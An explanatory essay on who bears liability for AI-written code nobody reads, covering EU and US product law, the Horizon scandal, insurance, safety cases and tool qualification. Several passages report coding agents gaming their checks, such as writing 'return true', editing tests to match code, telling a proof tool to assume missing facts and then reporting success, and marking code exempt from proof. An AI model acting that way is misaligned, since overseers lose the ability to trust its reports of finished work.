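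The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2015 case about pacemakers and implantable defibrillators made by Boston Scientific. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the court held that if a group of devices fails significantly more often than normal, every device in the group can count as defective, so a patient need not prove that their own was faulty. This should help people bringing claims about software, because every copy of a program usually contains the same fault.

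The directive gives some help to claimants who do need to know what happened inside the program. Once they have shown that their claim is plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also order the firm to present the evidence in an understandable form, and the firm may have to compile new documents from its existing records. For unread code, a firm might have to hand over the program, the prompts, the test results and the error logs. But a court can only order a firm to disclose evidence it has, so if nobody ever knew why a line of code was there, the firm has no explanation to disclose.

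The court must presume a defect if the firm fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the defect is of a kind that typically causes such damage, the court must presume that it caused the damage. If the science or technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely to be defective or that the defect was likely to have caused the damage.

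The firm can rebut any of these presumptions, but usually only by showing what the code did. A firm that never understood its code will find this hard, so under these rules its ignorance mainly weakens its own case.

It is less clear how often courts will find proof "excessively difficult" in cases about AI-generated code. The preamble mentions machine learning and innovative medical devices as signs of complexity. But a payment routine written by an agent is ordinary code, and an expert, perhaps with an AI model's help, may be able to work out what went wrong. To show that the proof was not excessively difficult, the firm would have to argue that an outsider could easily understand a program its own staff could not explain. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to benefit from this presumption, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026),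 a survey of national laws by the law firm Reed Smith.

### Defences

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it never marketed the product or put it into service, or that the defect arose from following a legal requirement. It also escapes liability if it shows that the defect probably appeared after it released the product. This last defence rarely helps with software, because the manufacturer remains liable for faulty updates and missing safety updates for as long as it controls them. Its liability is not reduced if a hacker exploited the fault, and no contract term can remove the injured person's rights.

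The development risk defence is the closest to "we didn't know". It protects a firm if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The preamble refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, and expressly rules out judging by what the firm itself knew. A fault that a competent reader could have found in an afternoon was therefore discoverable, even if nobody at the firm looked for it. The defence will probably cover even fewer faults as AI models get better at finding them, because it is hard to call a fault undiscoverable if an available model would have found it.

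Claimants have three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their rights normally end ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification, including one made through a software update, restarts the ten years.

### How many countries have changed their laws

The directive binds firms only once member states have written it into national law (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). The deadline is 9 December 2026, and most of the 27 states looked likely to miss it. Reed Smith's late-summer survey found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible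 progress.

Germany has since joined the first group, bringing it to at least four countries. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee in November backed a bill that would take effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

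If a state is late in passing a directive into national law, an injured person cannot normally rely on the directive against a private company. They would have to ask a court to interpret the old national law broadly, or sue the state for its delay. Even the states that act on time differ on some points. Freeman and colleagues list nine states that plan to keep the development risk defence or have already done so. Finland's draft leaves it out, so a manufacturer there would be liable even for a fault that nobody could have found.

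### How American law differs

The United States has no equivalent national law. Each state has its own rules on defective products, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app Character.AI as a product and let claims about its design go ahead. That decision does not bind other courts.

American product liability is also less strict than its reputation suggests. If one kettle in a thousand leaves the factory with a loose wire, the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. A software fault is usually in every copy, so it looks more like a design flaw. For design flaws, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable safer alternative existed, which brings back much of the argument about how careful the firm was. Most courts also reject product liability claims for purely financial losses,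 and claims over some approved medical implants face a further legal bar. But American claimants can demand far more documents before trial than most Europeans can.

Where carelessness matters, a firm's review records may be of little help. Farrag and Saber point out that an approval on a pull request doesn't record what the reviewer understood.

Congress has considered a national rule, the AI LEAD Act. The bill would treat AI systems as products, allow federal claims against their developers and ban liability waivers in user agreements, according to Oxford Political Review's *The Responsibility Vacuum*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026 a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when people misuse the models. Both proposals are about AI systems, so they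 might not cover a fixed payment routine that an agent wrote.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Liability law deals with harm after it has happened, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds duties that apply earlier. The Act covers most products with digital elements, from baby monitors to computer programs, but excludes medical devices, which have their own rules.

Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first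 two deadlines are the same and the final report is due within a month.

The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to find and fix vulnerabilities and keep technical documentation, or risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The act does not require anyone to have read the code, but 72 hours is a short time to work out what an unfamiliar program does. A firm that breaks a mandatory security rule may also face a presumption that its product was defective if someone is hurt as a result.

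### Does unread code leave a legal void?

Some writers think that responsibility can be lost when nobody understands the software. The Oxford Political Review article, by the graduate student Xiaolong Wang, imagines a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian because of braking code that an AI wrote and nobody read. When the court asks who is responsible, "the answer is silence", because the engineers did not write the code, the AI company calls its product a mere tool, and the manufacturer does not understand how the car works.

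A European court applying the new rules would treat the car as a product, physical injury as a loss that can be compensated, and the company that put its name on the car as the manufacturer. The company could not defend itself by saying that its engineers never read the code. Wang argues that product liability assumes a manufacturer who understood the product, but strict liability depends on whether the product was defective and caused the harm. Wang also accepts that the EU makes companies strictly liable for such software, and that the law would hold a manufacturer responsible for flaws it never understood.

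Ignorance is not much of a defence under negligence rules either, because courts compare a firm with a reasonably careful one. A firm that skips a check a careful firm would have done cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know what the check would have found. Criminal law is the main exception, because many offences require knowledge or intent, and a manager who had no idea what the code did may not be guilty of them.

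Firms may well be confused about whom to blame internally, but this need not delay an injured person's claim, because the claim is against the firm. *When the Code Your AI Wrote Fails a Patient* (Pradeep, 2026) cites a survey by the security company Aikido in which 53% of organisations blamed the security team when AI-related software failed, 45% blamed the developer and 42% blamed whoever merged the code. Aikido and Pradeep's company both sell tools for checking software, so they have an interest in making the problem look large.

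The word "void" is therefore too strong. Wang's article is still right that proof is a problem, as are losses that the rules do not cover and firms that cannot pay.

Some victims will never find out they have a claim. A presumption can't help a customer who doesn't know that a copy of their data survived in an old backup. Organisations also have less reason to check their software when fewer victims claim. Suppose only a third of the photo company's customers would ever claim, so a failure costs the company €1 million instead of €3 million. The €20,000 review then saves the company only €15,000 in expected compensation, so it will skip the review even though it is worth doing.

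Insolvency has the same effect. If the company has only €500,000, it cannot pay more than that. Its expected payment from shipping unread code is then €10,000, and the review would lower this by just €7,500. Small companies that build whole products with coding agents are likely to be in this position. The directive lets states set up funds for victims of insolvent firms, but does not require them to.

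European politicians are still arguing over how far liability should reach. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which concerned AI systems and not ordinary code that an agent had written. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, in October 2026 about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that parliamentarians are divided about bringing such rules back.

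### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Even a wealthy organisation may refuse to answer for its software. The worst British example involves Horizon, an accounting system written by people, which the Post Office used from 1999. It was built by ICL, which became part of Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing from local branches, and the Post Office demanded that the mostly self-employed subpostmasters who ran them make up the shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, according to the Oxford Political Review, courts wrongly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on the basis of Horizon's data. The Post Office continued to prosecute them even though it knew of at least two defects in the system.

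The Post Office insisted throughout that Horizon was robust, although its staff could not explain the shortfalls. The subpostmasters could not explain them either, because they had no access to the system's inner workings. In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and compared the Post Office's position to "maintaining that the earth is flat". In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute.

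Wang suggests that the scandal would have been far worse if an AI had written Horizon. That is possible, but the fact that people wrote it did little to help the subpostmasters for almost twenty years. Fujitsu's internal records of known errors eventually helped them, because experts could compare those records with the branches' accounts. A firm that ships code nobody has read might keep equally good records of faults or none at all.

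Strict product liability would not have solved the problem either, because the missing money was a purely financial loss and the Post Office was the accuser in court. The state owns the Post Office, so taxpayers have paid most of the more than £1 billion in compensation for its refusal to doubt its software.

English rules of evidence made that refusal easier. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it impractical. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant who wants to challenge the record has to produce that evidence, which the other side often holds.

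Under the new EU directive, a court may presume that a complex product was defective, because the manufacturer knows more about it than the injured person does. An English criminal court, by contrast, starts by presuming that the computer was right, even when the defendant knows far less about it than the prosecutor. The English presumption is hardest to justify for code that nobody has read, since nobody has checked how the program works.

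In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption, which was still in force when the consultation closed that April. Computer scientists and lawyers have proposed that anyone relying on a disputed computer record should first have to disclose the system's known faults and how the organisation managed them. The organisation would then have to show some reason for trusting its software, even if nobody understood every line of it.

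### Insurers and AI exclusions

Traynor's argument for strict liability relied partly on manufacturers being able to insure themselves, but some insurers have become reluctant to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader one for policies that protect directors and professional firms. It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

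An exclusion as broad as Berkley's could apply to a payment routine that contains no AI, because an AI agent wrote it. A narrower exclusion might apply only to harm from a model running inside the product. Few firms could say confidently which of their programs contain AI-generated code, so they may not learn whether they are covered until they make a claim. Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies for exclusions now that the directive has widened their liability.

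If exclusions spread, large firms can set money aside for claims, but small ones may go without cover. The photo company with €500,000 would then have only that sum to compensate its customers. Other insurers have started to sell policies designed for AI risks. An insurer that covers unread code cannot rely on anyone's understanding of it, so it has to base its price on evidence such as test results and the firm's record of failures.

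## The view that evidence can replace understanding

Some engineers think everyone should judge code as an insurer does when it prices unread code by its test results and failure record. In their view, a firm can responsibly ship code that nobody understands if it has good enough evidence of how the code behaves. Somebody still answers for the product and must be able to defend that evidence, but need not know why each line is there.

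### The compiler analogy

Hardly any programmers read the machine code they ship, the numerical instructions for the processor that a compiler produces from their source code. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, remembers older programmers who checked this output until they learned to trust it. Dash thinks the same may now happen to source code, with teams writing specifications and tests but never inspecting the program itself.

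The other half of the argument is that code was never safe just because a person wrote it. People wrote the faulty Horizon system. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, points out that a mathematical proof shows that a program meets its specification, regardless of who wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that with such a proof, we would not need to read the code, just as we don't read machine code now.

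One weakness of the analogy is that a compiler starts from a complete description of what the program should do. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* notes that anyone who knows C or Python can read a program and work out exactly what it does. If the program behaves oddly, the programmer has probably misunderstood the language, and the compiler is rarely at fault. A specification in English leaves much more open. Suppose a payment reaches the bank at 17:59, a minute before the new cut-off, and clears the fraud check at 18:02. When a developer writes the source code, they settle whether the payment goes out that evening before the compiler runs. A coding agent working from an English specification has to decide this itself, and the bank may never learn that there was a decision to make.

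Kleppmann's version of the analogy avoids this problem, because a formal specification would state the required behaviour exactly. He accepts that the hard part then becomes writing the right specification. Dash, who relies on ordinary tests, also wants people to do some of them, with "a named, accountable party".

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls which of a company's systems each employee can use. In July 2025 Justin McCarthy, its co-founder and chief technology officer, formed a team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan to see how far they could get without writing any code by hand. McCarthy (2026) described the result in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* on 6 February 2026. Under the team's rules, humans neither write nor review code.

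The team made little progress until it added tests, and then the agents cheated. To pass a narrow test, an agent would write "return true", an instruction that reports success without doing any work. A deletion routine written this way would confirm every customer's request without deleting anything, and it would pass a test that checked only for the confirmation. Adding more tests of the same kind was not enough, because the tests were stored alongside the program and an agent could change either one to match the other.

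The team responded by moving the tests out of the agents' reach. People still start by describing what they want, and StrongDM's *The Principles* allows this to be anything from a few sentences to an existing program. They also prepare "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish, such as joining a company, asking for access to a shared folder and opening it. The team often keeps these where the coding agents cannot see them, much as researchers hold back some data when training a model to check whether it has merely memorised the answers. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works well.

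StrongDM's software has to work with other companies' services, including Okta (which manages logins), Slack and Google Drive. Running thousands of tests an hour against the real services would exceed their usage limits and might look like an attack. The team therefore had agents build replicas, which it calls digital twins. As Willison understood it, the agents received a service's public technical documentation and wrote a small program that imitated the service. Taylor later explained that the team also aimed to make each replica fully compatible with the most popular software libraries for connecting to the real service. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compares each replica with the real service until it stops finding differences. The replicas also let the team rehearse failures that would be too dangerous to cause in a live system.

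Finally, the team judges the results by estimating "satisfaction", the fraction of all runs through all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, rather than asking whether every test passed. A language model can rate the runs. If it rates 970 out of 1,000 as satisfactory, satisfaction is 97%. The agents keep changing the code until the hidden scenarios pass consistently, and no one reads the code before release.

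McCarthy uses a fraction because much of the team's software contains AI agents, so its behaviour varies from run to run. That reason does not apply to a fixed payment routine, which should give the same result every time. A fraction also gives every failure the same weight. At 97%, a bank would want to know whether the thirty bad runs produced confusing screens or sent payments twice.

In the later *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (Chauhan, 2026), Chauhan recommends letting an agent finish without changing anything, because an agent told to fix a bug that does not exist may invent one and fix that. He also recommends that each change come with the agent's plan, a run showing the fault, the diff, a run showing the fault is gone, and a note of anything still uncertain. He admits that a checker can test for the wrong thing and that a replica can drift from the real service. He still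 holds the factory's owners responsible: "You're still on the hook for what ships."

### Objections to the factory

Willison visited the team in October 2025 and was impressed by its working demonstrations, but he was surprised to find unreviewed code in security software. He also doubted the economics, because McCarthy suggests that a team has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, an amount Willison puts at about $20,000 a month. *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026) announces Delinea's purchase of StrongDM, but neither the purchase nor a demonstration shows how often the software fails for customers.

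Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that an AI judge may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. It also gives the example of a customer who asks StrongDM how it built its product. An honest answer would be that agents wrote it, other agents tested it against replicas, and the satisfaction score was high enough. This would be of little use to the customer, because no industry standard sets a minimum score.

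The article also discusses who would be liable if such software failed. The EU's strict liability rules would not help StrongDM's customers because they are businesses, so they would depend on their contracts. According to the article, software contracts still disclaim liability in much the same words as when people wrote and reviewed every line. It suggests that a confident supplier could instead offer a warranty based on its scenarios or the accuracy of its replicas, though nobody had yet done so.

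Dex Horthy, who runs the coding-tools company HumanLayer, stopped reading his firm's code in July 2025. In *Harness Engineering is not Enough* (Horthy, 2026), he says the AI agents eventually hit a problem they could not solve. While the site was down and users were angry, he had to dig through code that nobody had read for three months. He blames the way AI companies train their models. During training, a model is rewarded if its solution to a programming task passes hidden tests. It is not penalised for a design that makes the code hard to change, because that difficulty appears only months later.

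If Horthy is right, StrongDM's hidden scenarios, like the training tests, can detect a program that misbehaves today but not one that is becoming impossible to change, which is roughly what Naur meant by a dead program. Horthy's evidence is one company's experience with models from mid-2025, and he sells a rival method in which people review plans and code. He concedes that he cannot prove models have failed to improve at this, because nobody has a good way to measure it.

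Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, proposes a compromise. He would let agents work without people reading their code only where a check takes little effort, runs often and is hard to pass with faulty code. One example is a nightly job that corrects a single kind of untidy code and produces a diff short enough to read in the morning. People would still read the code of billing systems and of login systems, which StrongDM's access software closely resembles, in keeping with his rule about payments and passwords.

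### Wrapping the code

Some medical software consultants think a firm can use AI-generated code in riskier products if it puts limits around the code. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) calls this "wrap, don't rewrite". It argues that no code complies with safety rules by itself, even code typed by a careful engineer, and that compliance comes from the evidence around the code. Innolitics sells this work, along with regulatory advice and a guarantee of clearance by the American regulator, so it has a strong commercial interest in the conclusion.

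Its example is a team of cardiologists who have vibe coded a program that looks for early signs of heart failure in recordings from a wearable heart monitor. The program works on their test data, but it has no documentation and handles errors badly. The consultants first treat it as a black box and write down what data it accepts, what it must produce and how accurate it must be. Next they list what could go wrong, such as a corrupted recording or a false alarm, and choose a safeguard for each. They then build a wrapper, a second program that rejects bad data before it reaches the original, catches crashes and blocks results outside a plausible range. They also replace any insecure libraries that the AI chose. Finally, they test the whole product and make a traceability table linking each requirement to a safeguard and a passed test.

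Engineers used similar arrangements long before language models. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described how a simple, well-understood controller could supervise a complicated one and take over if it malfunctioned. The method works best when a small program can detect a dangerous output. A wrapper around an unread pulse routine could block a pulse that comes too soon after the last heartbeat, and send one itself if the heart has gone too long without beating. A wrapper around the bank's payment routine could refuse a second payment with the same reference number.

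A wrapper works less well when the wrong answer looks normal. If the cardiologists' program calls a sick patient healthy, the result is within the permitted range. A wrapper around a deletion routine could stop it from erasing a million records at once, but could not detect a copy in an old backup that nobody had configured it to check.

A wrapper also reduces the amount of code that someone has to understand, but someone still has to understand the wrapper, because an unread one would offer little protection. Innolitics' own rules for working with agents go further than its slogan suggests. They require someone to review the diff and sign it off, even when the code passes its tests.

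### Safety cases

A firm has to organise all this evidence, or it could pile up test results and declare itself satisfied. Dangerous industries usually use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator has to set out the argument, and the regulator can then look for flaws in it.

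A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. For a pacemaker, the main claim might be that the device never leaves a patient without a heartbeat for more than two seconds. The manufacturer could divide this into claims that the pulse routine always responds in time, that a backup circuit takes over if it does not, and that these patients can tolerate a two-second gap. Tests or a proof might support the claim about the routine. Engineers could check the backup by switching the routine off on a test bench and measuring the delay. The claim about patients needs medical evidence, which software testing cannot supply.

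A safety case does not have to treat unread code as unsafe. In a conventional safety case, engineers' reading of the code is one piece of evidence, and it matters most for faults that the tests were not designed to find. If nobody has read the code, the manufacturer has to find other evidence for the same claim or make a weaker claim. A pacemaker manufacturer might, for example, offer the device only to patients whose own heartbeat would keep them alive if the pulses stopped.

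The evidence also has to be about the code actually in use, which is difficult when agents change it many times a day. *Assay* (Tiwari and Vass, 2026) proposes tying each claim to a digital fingerprint of the code it covers and everything that code depends on. If an agent alters the shared routine that reads the clock, the earlier test results for the bank's cut-off expire at once, even though nobody has changed the cut-off itself. The change can then go ahead only if it passes fixed rules, which are applied without an AI model. One rule stops an agent from deleting a failing test.

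Even a complete safety case can be wrong. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had one when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

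### Tool qualification

Safety engineers already have rules for when to trust a tool's output, and these rules are a good test of the compiler analogy. In aviation, the main software standard is DO-178C. A firm that wants to rely on a tool without fully checking its output by hand must qualify the tool under a companion standard, DO-330, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains. To qualify the tool, the firm has to produce evidence before it relies on the output.

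*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program-checking tool of that name, lists what DO-330 would require for it:

- a document stating what the tool should do and where its limits are
- a plan for verifying that it does so
- a process for reporting and resolving faults
- controls that keep developers on the exact version that was qualified

The requirements are strictest for tools that could introduce an error into the aircraft's software, such as code generators. For the most critical software, the makers of a code generator have to develop it about as rigorously as the flight software itself. The requirements are lighter for testing tools, which can only fail to detect an error.

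Standards for other industries use the same reasoning. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, has the firm assess whether a fault in the tool could lead to a fault in the car, and how likely someone would be to catch it. IEC 61508, for industrial equipment, applies its most demanding class to tools whose output ends up in the running program. It requires evidence that these tools match their specification or manual.

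A language model fits these rules badly. A compiler's manual specifies which programs it accepts and what each statement means, but nobody can write an equivalent manual for a tool that accepts any request in English. The same request may also produce different code on different days. Engineers can usually find out what triggers a compiler fault and warn other users, but a model's mistake may depend on the wording of a prompt and never recur. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) concludes that AI code generation would need the strictest category of qualification. Each new version of the model would have to go through this slow and expensive process again, and its maker might withdraw it before a firm had finished qualifying it.

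These rules also show that engineers trust compilers less than the analogy suggests. Aviation has perhaps the most demanding rules of any field, and firms there often leave the compiler unqualified and test the compiled program thoroughly instead. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires engineers to verify any machine code the compiler adds that does not correspond directly to the source, so someone does sometimes look at the machine code.

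### Checking the output instead

This practice weakens the analogy that defenders of evidence draw, but it supports their view just as much. If an aviation firm can use an unqualified compiler because it verifies the result, it could in principle use an unqualified language model in the same way. ISO 26262 also allows a firm to skip qualification when it can be highly confident of catching the tool's errors.

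The safety specialist Peter Ladkin (2025) wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the quick answer to whether code from a language model can meet any of these standards is "no". He noted that IEC 61508 has more than fifty documentation requirements for software, and that no one would believe model output stating that all of them had been met. This is a good reason not to rely on a model to certify its own code. It is a weaker objection when a firm's engineers produce the documents and check them against the code.

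In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to produce some of the necessary evidence automatically. They had a language model write Java control programs for two ground robots and an underwater vehicle. Their system turned each program into mathematical models and passed these to three checking tools. When a check failed, the system turned the failure into instructions for the language model, which tried again. All 15 runs ended with code that passed every check. None of the 30 single attempts without this feedback did, and neither did repeated attempts that corrected only compilation errors.

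This is one of the better demonstrations that checking can replace reading, because the developer never has to read the mathematical models. But the programs were small, with at most 618 lines of code. People also had to prepare between 23 and 81 requirements for each vehicle, and much of the understanding went into preparing them. Wei and colleagues call the result a step towards certification.

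Checking the output also means trusting the checker. DO-330 requires a firm to qualify any checking tool whose results it relies on, and *ESBMC*'s list describes what this involves. Qualifying a checker is still much easier than qualifying a language model, because the firm can keep using one version that does the same thing every time.

Agents may try to bypass even a very good checker. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove part of an encryption program, it inserted a command telling the proof tool to assume the missing facts, and then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned the trick. The agent then began marking parts of the code as exempt from proof. Philipp could not ban exemptions outright, because some are legitimate, so a person still has to judge them.

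## The view that makers of coding tools should share the liability

Philipp and StrongDM both had to catch agents that cheated on their checks, but neither had trained the models. The companies that train them, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are best placed to stop the cheating. Some lawyers and politicians think the makers of AI tools should pay for the harm those tools do. For AI-generated code, a firm would still be liable for its product, but the firm or the injured person could also claim against the company whose agent wrote the faulty part.

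The case for shared liability is strongest for mistakes that a model makes repeatedly. A few companies make the models behind most coding agents, so the same mistake can end up in thousands of products. A model might regularly leave out jitter, for example, as Ronacher's agent did. In an invented example, 1,000 firms each spend €5,000 finding and fixing the omission, or €5 million in total, while the model's maker could perhaps train the model to stop making it for €500,000. The maker is also more likely to notice the pattern, because it hears from many customers who each think the mistake was a one-off. But if the customers bear all the costs, the maker gains only goodwill from spending the €500,000.

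A small firm like the photo company often cannot pay for the harm, so its customers would also gain from being able to claim against a large tool maker, which usually can.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley said that when AI products cause serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Both were discussing agents that had hacked into computer systems. It is easier to blame the maker for such an attack than for a payment routine that its tool wrote and a bank chose to release.

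### What the terms of service say

Tool makers' contracts put most of the risk on their customers. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 documents covering nine tools: those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, plus GitHub Copilot, Amazon's CodeWhisperer, JetBrains AI Assistant, Cursor, Replit and Sourcegraph Cody. Two researchers independently read the versions online in February 2026 and sorted the clauses by subject. The providers typically gave users the rights to the generated code and consistently made them responsible for checking that it was correct and lawful.

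OpenAI requires users to evaluate the output, with human review "as appropriate". Anthropic's consumer terms put use of its services "solely at your own risk" and cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Replit warns that its AI's code may be wrong or incomplete and accepts no liability for its accuracy.

The providers differ more over indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's losses from a legal claim. Replit's users must cover any loss the company suffers because of their use of the platform. Cursor's users must cover claims that arise from unauthorised use, breaches of the law or content they submitted. JetBrains' indemnity includes claims about the AI's output, and a clause like that could undo a rule that made toolmakers share liability. If an injured person won €100,000 from JetBrains over a routine its assistant had written,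 JetBrains could try to recover the money from the firm that used the assistant.

OpenAI in turn indemnifies business customers against some claims about output. The indemnity does not cover beta services, or customers who ignored or switched off the relevant "citation, filtering or safety features". Citations and filters help catch copied text, which fits the promises OpenAI and Microsoft made in 2023 to defend business customers against copyright claims. Treude quotes no term under which a provider would pay because its code did not work. This difference makes some sense, because a provider chooses what to train its model on but not what its customers build.

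A large bank would probably negotiate better terms than these, and some of the documents, such as Anthropic's consumer terms, were not written for such customers. Treude criticizes the terms more broadly for treating everything an agent does as the user's own act. That made sense when the tools only completed a line of code, but an agent may now plan and carry out a long series of changes. Treude suggests recording separately who started a piece of work, approved the plan, carried it out and merged the result. After the bank's double payments, such a record could help show whether the fault lay in the request, the agent's work or the decision to release.

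Terms of service bind only the people who accept them. A pacemaker patient never agreed to Anthropic's terms, so whether the patient can bring a claim against Anthropic depends on the general law.

### Coding tools under EU product law

The EU's Product Liability Directive also holds component manufacturers liable. A component can be a physical part, a piece of software or a digital service, as long as it is built into the product or connected to it. If a pacemaker company buys a model that classifies heart rhythms and puts it in the device, the model is a component and its supplier is liable for its defects. The Oxford Political Review article describes the EU as moving towards liability for both the company that uses an AI system and the company that made it, which is a fair description of the rules for AI inside a product.

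A coding agent, however, never goes into the pacemaker. The device would keep working if the agent's maker closed down, so the agent is more like the lathe that shaped a part than the part itself. The pulse routine is in the device and could count as a component, but it is unclear who manufactured it. If the pacemaker company had hired a software firm to write the routine, that firm could be liable as its manufacturer, and a patient could argue that the agent did the same job. The tool maker would reply that it supplied a general tool, never saw the routine and never agreed to put it in a pacemaker. It is probably more natural to say that the pacemaker company made the routine itself, using a tool.

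Even if a court sided with the patient on this, a component manufacturer is not liable when the defect comes from the design of the finished product or the product manufacturer's instructions. The tool maker would therefore examine the company's prompts. If the company had never told the agent how quickly the routine must respond, the fault might be the company's.

The patient could also argue that the coding agent was itself a defective product. A court would then ask how safe the public was entitled to expect the agent to be, taking into account how its maker presented it. The maker would have a stronger defence if it had told users to review all code, and a weaker one if it had advertised that nobody needs to read the code. Courts have not yet decided any of these points under the new directive.

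### The AI LEAD Act

An American bill would reach the tool makers more directly. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced on 29 September 2025, would let people sue the developer of an AI system in federal court on any of four grounds:

- The developer was careless in designing the system.
- It was careless about instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
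- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer took all possible care.

An injured person who claims careless design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so it could help a bank customer whose payment went out twice. The EU directive does not protect that customer.

A coding agent fits the bill's definition of an AI system, which would make Anthropic or OpenAI the developer and the bank a "deployer". A deployer is liable if it substantially modifies the system or deliberately misuses it. Otherwise, the court must dismiss the deployer from the case at the deployer's request, provided that the developer is taking part in the case and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place.

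This means a bank that used the agent as intended but released the code unread could leave the case. Only other laws, such as state negligence rules, would then give it a reason to check the code next time. A court might avoid this by reading the bill literally. The definition covers software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)" to help make decisions, which could include the bank's fixed payment routine. The bank would then be the routine's developer and strictly liable for its defects. The sponsors probably did not intend to cover ordinary payment software, and the bill would work better if it dealt with AI-generated code explicitly.

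The bill's ban on liability waivers extends to terms that "unreasonably" limit liability, so a $100 cap would be an obvious target.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as "Introduced" in late August 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Newer proposals concentrate on harm that AI agents do directly. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. According to Roll Call, Hawley planned to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes congresswoman Lori Trahan's draft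 CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

### What a tool maker cannot know or test

Senator Josh Hawley's office (2025), in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, compared AI to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker. A coding agent is more like the machine that moulded the toy. The machine's maker may not know what its customer produces and never sees the finished car.

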